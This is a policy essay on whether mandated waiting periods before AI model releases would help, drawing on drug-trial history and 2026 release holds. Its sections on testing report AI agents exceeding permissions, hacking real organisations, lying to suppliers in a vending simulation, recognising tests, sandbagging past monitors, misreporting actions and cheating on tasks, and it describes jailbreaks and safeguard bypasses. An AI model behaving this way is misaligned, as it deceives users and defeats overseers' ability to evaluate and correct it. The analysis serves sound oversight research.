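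The 30 days are also a small part of the process. Nguyen writes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that more than a year passes on average between a company's first meeting with the FDA about an application and the final submission. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot programme to speed up this preparation. According to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*, the programme pairs companies with research institutions and lets them submit applications in parts. Reviewers may then be able to start reading before the application is complete.

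### The gap between the first volunteer and the next

The clearest example of a wait that produces information comes once a trial has started. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart and finished dosing the group in little more than an hour.

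Within 90 minutes of his dose, each of the six men had a severe inflammatory reaction, with headache, nausea and falling blood pressure. By that night they were critically ill and their organs were failing. All of them survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The trial had a wait between volunteers, but it was too short to be useful. If the staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, they would almost certainly have seen the reaction and stopped. Suppose that every one of *k* volunteers would react to the drug, and that the staff dose one person, wait for time *T* and then dose all the others unless the first falls ill. The expected number of people harmed is

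1 + (*k* − 1) × (1 − *F*(*T*)),

where *F*(*T*) is the chance that the first reaction is visible within the gap. With six volunteers and a ten-minute gap, *F*(*T*) is close to zero and all six are harmed. With a two-hour gap it is close to one, and only the first is harmed. If the reaction took five days to appear, the two-hour gap would be no better than the ten-minute one.

The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, issued guidance in 2007 that recommended giving a risky new drug to one volunteer first and observing that person before treating the next. The guidance didn't set a single waiting time for all drugs. The right wait depends on how the drug works and how soon a reaction is likely to appear, so a wait that is long enough for one drug could be too short for another.

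A trial in Rennes, France, showed another way such a wait can fail. In January 2016, a group of volunteers were taking daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474. One man fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the others in his group another dose before they stopped the trial. He later died, and several of the others needed hospital treatment.

The harm took days to appear, so a gap of a few hours after the first dose wouldn't have helped. But the night after the fifth dose was long enough to call off the sixth. The staff already had a warning sign, and someone needed to recognise that it might be serious and tell the clinic not to continue. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017 to expand its advice on repeated doses and on when to stop a trial.

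### Who has to act on the evidence

Time helped in these cases when a study could reveal the harm, someone was watching for it, and someone had the power to act on the result. The dilevalol trials met all three conditions. In London, doctors were watching and could stop the trial, but on its schedule the harm did not show in time. In Rennes, the evidence arrived before the next dose, but nobody used it.

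The same conditions matter after a drug goes on sale. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and requires another study to confirm that patients benefit. Patients get the drug sooner, but the process relies on the company finishing the study and on the FDA acting if the drug fails.

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that half of these approvals had become ordinary ones by the end of 2021, after a median of 3.2 years. The FDA or the company had withdrawn another 12%. Among withdrawn approvals from 2002 to 2011, the median time to withdrawal was 9.7 years, during which patients could still take the drug.

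In 2014 the FDA confirmed that it expected companies to have the follow-up study under way, or at least its design agreed, by the time of approval. For approvals in the decade to 2021, the median time to conversion was only 2.3 years. Some of this improvement is an illusion, because a drug approved in 2020 could be counted only if its study finished quickly. But it makes sense to arrange the study before approval, while the company still needs something from the regulator.

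Since 2007, the FDA has had the power to require safety studies after approval, but whether it uses that power well is disputed. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, describes a critique in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that accused the FDA of doing too little to make companies complete the studies. The agency denied the accusation.

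These later studies matter because no trial of ordinary size can find a harm that affects 1 patient in 50,000, or one that occurs only when patients combine the drug with something the trial excluded. AI developers have a similar problem, since some faults may appear only when millions of people use a model in ways its testers didn't try. A longer wait before release can't uncover those faults unless testers reproduce that use.

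## What more testing time would reveal about a model

Some faults in a new model show up within hours, while others take experts weeks to find. How much a waiting period could help depends on which kind of fault the model has and how the developer responds to it.

### How faults come to light

Automated tests are the fastest. A developer can put thousands of prepared prompts to a new model and have another model grade the replies. One common test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. A prepared test can also catch a drop in refusals like the one SecureBio noticed in GPT-6.2 within four days. Running the same prompts for another month would reveal very little more.

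Faults that nobody has written a test for take longer to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a small trial in which an auditing model could give Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with ordinary office software. In one case, it got Opus 4.6 to fill a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Some kinds of misuse in this trial were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 did about as badly in the same trial. It had been on sale for more than two months when Opus 4.6 came out, but Anthropic found the weakness only when it built a new test environment.

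According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using public benchmarks and existing tools. They rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can build tests for the particular model and run them often enough to rule out chance. The paper bases these judgments on published evaluations and conversations with experts. It would be better to give two equal teams the same model for different lengths of time, but nobody seems to have done this.

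The time experts need is also changing. For certain kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. At that ratio, a jailbreak that took ten minutes on the weaker model would take almost seven hours on the stronger one, so a wait that suits this year's models may be too short for next year's. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a developer that waited until nobody could find another would never release a model.

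Other faults appear only in long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to do what it takes to maximise profits. Opus 4.6 agreed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told a customer that a $3.50 refund was coming, then decided not to send it. Anthropic points out that the instructions were unusually direct in inviting this. Still, a single question and answer couldn't have shown how the model treats people it has dealt with for months.

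Groups of agents can also do things that a single agent wouldn't. METR investigated the agents' behaviour after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, agents with an impossible task looked for a way out and ended up working together on an unauthorised message board.

Such tests also carry risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer testing under these conditions gives agents more chances to do harm, unless testers first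 make the environment more secure.

Finally, some faults appear only in wide public use, as GPT-4o's flattery did in April 2025. Developers can reproduce part of that use before release. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI company's employees don't use a model the way the general public does. OpenAI also builds tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a hold on one model's public release delays evidence that could be used to test the next.

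Outsiders can also change a model after its release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that extra training or new tools can give a model abilities it lacked during testing, and that researchers have removed safety training for as little as $200. The models in its examples are a few generations old, but the problem remains for any model whose weights are public.

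### What an extra day of testing is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw. (The letter stood earlier for the chance that a wait changes a decision, which is now a product of several numbers.) If the flaw exists, let *D*₁ be the chance that testers have found it by the original release date and *D*₂ the chance that they have found it by the later one. Let *q* be the chance that finding it changes the decision, and *L* the loss that the changed decision avoids. The value of waiting is then

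*p* × (*D*₂ − *D*₁) × *q* × *L* − the cost of delay.

Suppose that on each day of testing there is a 5% chance of finding a flaw that nobody has found yet. The chance of having found it by day *t* is

*D*(*t*) = 1 − 0.95ᵗ,

which comes to 30% by day 7, 79% by day 30 and 99% by day 90. If one model in ten has a serious flaw and the developer always acts on a finding, extending the tests from 7 to 30 days is worth

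0.10 × (0.785 − 0.302) × 1 × *L* = 4.8% of *L*,

before subtracting the cost of delay. Going from 30 to 90 days adds only 2.0% of *L*, although it takes more than twice as many extra days. If *q* is zero, neither extension is worth anything, however good the testers are.

The right length of testing depends on the loss from each day of delay. If that loss is 0.05% of *L*, testing from day 7 to day 30 is clearly worth the total loss of 1.15% of *L*, but testing for another 60 days isn't worth the further 3%. The best time to stop would be around day 45, when the expected benefit of another day of testing falls below the daily loss.

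*L* is smaller when a developer can undo a release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It is larger when the developer publishes the weights, because *L* then includes whatever people do with the model for years afterward.

The formula also leaves out a benefit of longer tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time reduces false alarms, because testers can try to reproduce a worrying result before reporting it. A waiting period might therefore reduce needless restrictions as well as bad releases.

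### Diminishing returns

The 5% is an assumption, and a constant rate is probably wrong. Testers find the easy flaws first, so the flaws that remain after a month are mostly harder to find. The table uses an invented rate for each kind of flaw to show how the calculation changes.

| Kind of flaw | Chance of discovery each day | Found by day 7 | Found by day 30 | Found by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
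| Automated tests reveal it | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Experts have to probe for it | 5% | 30% | 79% | 99% |
| It needs long tasks or many agents | 1% | 7% | 26% | 60% |
| It appears only in wide public use | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | | 34% | 51% | 65% |

With this mixture, extending the tests from 7 to 30 days is worth 1.7% of *L* instead of 4.8%. Extending them to 90 days adds another 1.3% of *L*. About a third of the flaws are still hidden after 90 days, and most of those would stay hidden however long testing continued.

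The averages hide how late some flaws are found. For flaws that only show up in long tasks or with many agents, detection rises by 19 percentage points in the 23 days before day 30 and by another 34 points in the 60 days after it. If these flaws are also the most dangerous, as annawang's proposal for a wait of up to 90 days suggests, a month may be an awkward compromise, because it is longer than automated tests need but too short to find most of them.

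### Tests that don't exist yet

Testing is only useful if the testers have a test that could reveal the flaw. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built one to measure whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, according to noze, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI published results from a different test. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero would have had too favourable a view of the model. Even zero failures in 1,000 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of 3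 in 1,000, by the rule of three. OpenAI amended its system card on September 9 to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

If the law had required OpenAI to hold Astra for another 30 days, AISI's result might have arrived in time. That assumes AISI had access to the model and worked at the same speed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have changed anything, since it could have cited its own test.

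Extra testing time also adds little when a model already gets nearly everything on a test right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track the model's progress in this area. Opus 4.6 had also passed most of the short tests meant to rule out that a model could do an AI researcher's job, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher, though some thought it might with better supporting software.

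Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for some ability, a developer should either presume it has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. That seems right, but good tests take time to build. Testers can build most of a new test on the previous model while the next one is still in training, so they shouldn't wait for a hold on the finished model to start designing it.

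Computing power matters as well as time. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation, so a low limit makes a model look weaker than it is. The software around the model, called a scaffold, can matter as much. On one research task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, gives the result as a 427-fold speed-up, compared with a threshold of 100-fold. A tester with a month and little computing power could easily underestimate a model more than a tester with a week and a lot of computing power.

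More testing time also can't replace access to the inside of a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who can examine the network itself can detect some faults much more easily, such as a hidden trigger planted in training. Testers who can only send prompts and read replies may not find these faults even with a full 90-day hold.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 and measured how well it recognised tests. When asked to pick out the test from one test conversation and one real one, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Given a single test conversation, it recognised the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of its interactions, down from 11.0%, so testers are now less able to spot the problem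 by reading what the model writes.

Suppose that a flaw appears only when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, and that it detects a random 45.5% of tests. The daily chance of finding the flaw then falls from 5% to 2.7%, and the chance of finding it by day 30 falls from 79% to 56%. More days of testing can make up for that, unless the model detects every test a particular tester runs, in which case that tester won't find the flaw however long they test.

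Hiding the signs of a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has found evidence that these models hide dangerous aims on their own initiative, but that is less reassuring when a model is good at recognizing tests.

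Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because of this problem. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time". In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo said its work shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model.

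The LessWrong critique says this should have been "a flashing alarm" and that Anthropic treated it as a footnote. That goes a little too far, because an inconclusive test isn't a bad result, and Anthropic published Apollo's statement and said it wanted to keep working on the problem. But Anthropic launched the model without the evidence the test was supposed to provide. AISI, with even less time, did report finding no sabotage of safety research, but it warned that a model might sabotage such research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

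The Apollo case is probably the best evidence that a mandated wait could help, because a specialist tester named time as an obstacle. It is much less clear how long a wait the case supports, because Apollo didn't publish an estimate of the time it needed. If the experiments needed four months, a 30-day wait would still have ended without an answer. The model is also getting better at detecting tests, so the experiments would have had to be realistic enough to avoid detection.

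### Too few testers and faster machines

Charnock and colleagues assume that a longer testing period means more hours of expert work, but this may not hold if every frontier developer has to submit its models to the same few organisations. If a team has to divide a 30-day hold equally between three models, each gets ten days of work. With a 5% chance of finding a given flaw on each day of work, the team has a 40% chance of finding it in ten days, about half its chance in 30.

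The US government has the same problem with expertise. Under the executive order of June 2026, participating developers give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation concedes that this would take longer, but it would also bring in people who can do the testing.

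AI may make testing faster. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip. That would take 1,000 such chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips about three days. A law that counts days would treat these two searches very differently, even though they would be about equally thorough.

Some of the work has to happen in order, however. To follow up suspicious behaviour in Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched 20 auditing agents at once, combined their findings, had a model choose 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated this about 50 times. More computers would allow more agents in each round, but a new round can't start until a person or model has read the results of the previous one. Through this process, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs, but sometimes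 complied when the request used a molecular formula or looked like an advanced exam question.

Automated testers may also share the blind spots of the models they test. A version of Opus 4.5 conducted and scored the main set of behavioural audits for Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating it. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand, which could let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation. A few extra days would help by giving people time to read the code.

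### What developers did with the findings

The other unknown is *q*, the chance that a finding changes the decision, which is sometimes high. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that the model could break out of a web browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It could also combine several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. These findings led to the "Critical" rating, and OpenAI slowed the release to add more safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities.

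Findings about behaviour can have the same effect. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

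In other cases the developer noted the finding and released the model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, and that it was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. It judged neither problem serious enough to affect the release. After the vending machine results, it advised customers to be careful about instructing the model to pursue a single goal at all costs.

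Anthropic judged that Mythos 5's capabilities did not cross the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It released the model with safeguards. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even though incidents in cyber evaluations that summer had led it to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

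Outside criticism doesn't necessarily change a decision. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic had no obligation to hold the model back until it had a better argument.

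These cases don't give a reliable figure for *q*. Developers usually publish system cards for models they have decided to release, so the cards contain many findings that didn't stop a launch. News reports have the opposite bias, because a cancelled release makes a better story than a routine one. Still, developers seem to have acted most decisively when a result clearly failed to meet a standard. When the result was ambiguous, they tended to release the model, sometimes with extra safeguards. If that pattern holds, extra testing time is most valuable when it can clarify an ambiguous result, as Apollo's further experiments might have done.

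A flaw found late in a waiting period also leaves little time for a fix. If testers have a 5% chance each day of finding any remaining flaw, about one in eight of the flaws found during a 30-day hold would turn up in the last week. The developer would then have to repair the model and let testers check the repair in a few days, or extend the wait voluntarily. Transformer reported that AISI ran out of time in this way with GPT-5.5. Even without a late discovery, Charnock and colleagues warn, a model may change so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer describe the version customers get.

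## What happened when releases were held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic held back one frontier model because of its capabilities, and the US government interrupted or limited the release of two more. These holds show how companies and officials use extra time when they have a real model to consider, though none was strictly a waiting period, because nobody fixed its length in advance.

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version in February, then larger ones in May and August. Outside researchers used the time to study possible misuse, and OpenAI worked on detecting machine-written text. Meanwhile, two recent graduates published their own version of the full model. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released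 the full model it had been withholding, so the hold changed only the release date.

The table counts how long the general public had to wait in each case.

| Model | Who imposed the hold | Who else had access meanwhile | Start | Public access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI | Research partners | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 264 |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | More than 50 organisations | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 |
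| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Nobody | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | A small group of partners | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 |

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It had been using the model internally for six weeks. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company immediately gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

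Their job was to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model this good. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details and promised to reveal them after a fix.

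This benefit differs from cooling off and information accrual because it didn't require anyone to change their mind about Mythos or learn anything new about it. The time went into making other people's software harder to attack, which is why Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction "sounds necessary". But it worked only because defenders had the model. If Anthropic had left Mythos unused for nine weeks, the maintainers would probably still not know about most of those flaws.

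Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. It planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model, and in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. On June 9 it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many probably harmless requests as well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

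Because of the hold, the public got a product with stronger safeguards than Anthropic could have offered in April, and some software was safer by the time the product was released.

It is much less clear that a legally fixed wait would have done the same. Anthropic found the danger first, then held the model until it was satisfied with the safeguards, so the hold was an approval gate the company set for itself. A mandatory 30-day hold would have changed nothing. If it had been counted from the first internal use, it would have run out on March 26, before Anthropic had announced the model. If it had been counted from the announcement, it would have ended a month before Anthropic was ready.

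The harm that the hold prevented is also hard to estimate, because no company released a similar model without a hold that spring for comparison. A count of the flaws that maintainers had fixed by June 9, when Fable 5 launched, would help. Anthropic promised a public report on the project within 90 days, but that deadline fell on July 6, four weeks after the launch. Anthropic also kept its own access throughout, so the hold widened the gap between the models available inside the company and those available to the public.

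The hold on the model's full hacking ability never really ended. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, who have to apply and qualify. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November with the same division between a guarded and a less guarded version. Anthropic now vets users instead of waiting, which makes sense if the risk depends on who has the model and doesn't fade with time.

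### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also led President Trump to sign Executive Order 14409 on June 2 (Khan gives the date as June 1). The White House had postponed a signing planned for May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

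*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose which trusted partners get the model early.

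The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a covered model could spend a month with the government and then several more with selected companies. It also includes no procedure for when the government finds something dangerous. Taking part is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to block a release and rules out using it to create any mandatory licence or preclearance.

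The administration argues that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates security problems that no single agency can handle, and that heavy regulation would slow American companies down. A voluntary review is a reasonable compromise between those aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that early access could help agencies spot vulnerabilities and possible abuse sooner. It also says the scheme could fail if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

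The definition depends only on cyber ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president couldn't lawfully have required permits without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. That may be true of a general permit system, but ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to take a frontier model off the market.

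### Fable 5 goes offline

The controls took effect on June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

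On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 was less guarded than Fable 5 but came back first, though only for vetted users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

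By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

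Fable 5 therefore came back with something new, but it is less clear that it came back much safer. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried on the exploit task, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 didn't keep this ability from them. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but outsiders can easily check its claim about other models.

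Officials didn't have those results on June 12. Suppose they thought there was a 10% chance that the bypass opened up the model's full hacking ability, and that a day of such exposure would do 50 times as much harm as a day offline. The expected harm of leaving the model on was then

0.10 × 50 = 5

times the cost of switching it off, so switching it off was the right choice. It stayed right until the chance fell below 1 in 50. Trying the same prompts on other models should have taken days rather than weeks, so the start of the hold is easier to defend than the end. The government may have wanted its own experts to confirm the results and test the new classifier, which would account for some of the remaining time.

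Even critics of the administration accepted part of this. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" but agreed that the government can't ignore AI's serious risks to national security. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, conceded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

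But Anthropic could probably have built the classifier while the model was still on sale, since it says it keeps updating its classifiers as people find new ways around them. Users could have exploited the bypass for about two more weeks, which matters only if the bypass was more dangerous than Anthropic's tests suggest. The hold surely made the fix more urgent. It may also have made the classifier stricter than necessary, because Anthropic had to satisfy a government that was keeping its main product offline.

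### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Citing security concerns, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

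OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on June 26. Altman wrote that day that it was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on", so in this case we know that the public got the model exactly 13 days late.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI went along with the process because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks.

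CAISI tested the model during those 13 days, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The limited release ended after the testing and a series of meetings. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that the public would get the model on July 9. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios article published on July 8, quoted a source as saying that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said the tests and meetings were voluntary and the timing was entirely up to the company.

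A week earlier, however, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovConWire reported. Both statements can be literally true, because Fable 5 was under a legal order and GPT-5.6 was subject only to a request. But OpenAI received that request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best model off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the executive order created an approval system that is involuntary in practice. The Center for American Progress agrees, and is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed to the request. That is very likely, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a government that was still writing its rules.

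It is harder to tell whether the hold also changed the model. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

OpenAI's documents don't settle whether it strengthened the safeguards between its June 26 announcement and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9. Both describe the main safeguards, which are classifiers that check answers as the model writes them and a larger model that reviews suspicious cases. Only the card mentions classifiers that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, but the announcement was much shorter, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI added them in between. According to the card, the new safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity compared with previous models, but that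 figure doesn't show whether they improved on the version the partners had in June.

To know whether the hold improved the release, outsiders would need a list of the changes, the date OpenAI decided on each one, and some idea of which could have waited until after the launch.

The partners may also have helped by giving feedback, which OpenAI planned to use to find out where the safeguards were getting in the way of legitimate work.

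A security review can also miss faults of a different kind. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although it still did so rarely. METR caught the model cheating so often on METR's software tasks that it didn't trust its own estimate of the model's abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with these faults and later confirmed, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, that the model often overstepped its limits. The officials who had asked for the hold were worried about hackers, and spending more time on that risk wouldn't have fixed these faults.

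### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to work out how the voluntary reviews would run. The White House finished the framework on time and went through it with companies on August 4 but doesn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Even the companies don't have a copy of the framework, according to another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9. They saw a draft and proposed changes, but at the August meeting the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the final version, so they are working largely from memory. The article also reports that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the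 framework was still not public, and outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

There is a decent argument for keeping the test secret. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. That argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. The FDA can protect a company's trade secrets while publishing the rules for putting a drug trial on hold, including the 30-day limit. The White House could likewise publish who chooses the partners, how long they have the model before everyone else, and what ends a hold, without revealing any test questions.

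Secrecy also makes a hold less useful. Developers that don't know which results would delay a launch can't look for those problems months earlier and fix them, so they have to submit the model and negotiate. The public can't tell whether officials held a model back because of a test result, a political dispute or simple caution. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, and gives the example of an administration secretly granting one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It would keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power explicit and temporary, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

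The White House says it is still working with industry on how to carry out the framework. After the GPT-5.6 talks, Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly. But OpenAI is one of the companies taking part in the talks. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, as Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and the secrecy may give large firms a head start.

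America's allies are also outside the process. In September, US officials reportedly asked that American agencies test new models before Britain's AISI did, and Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Conner says another open question is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

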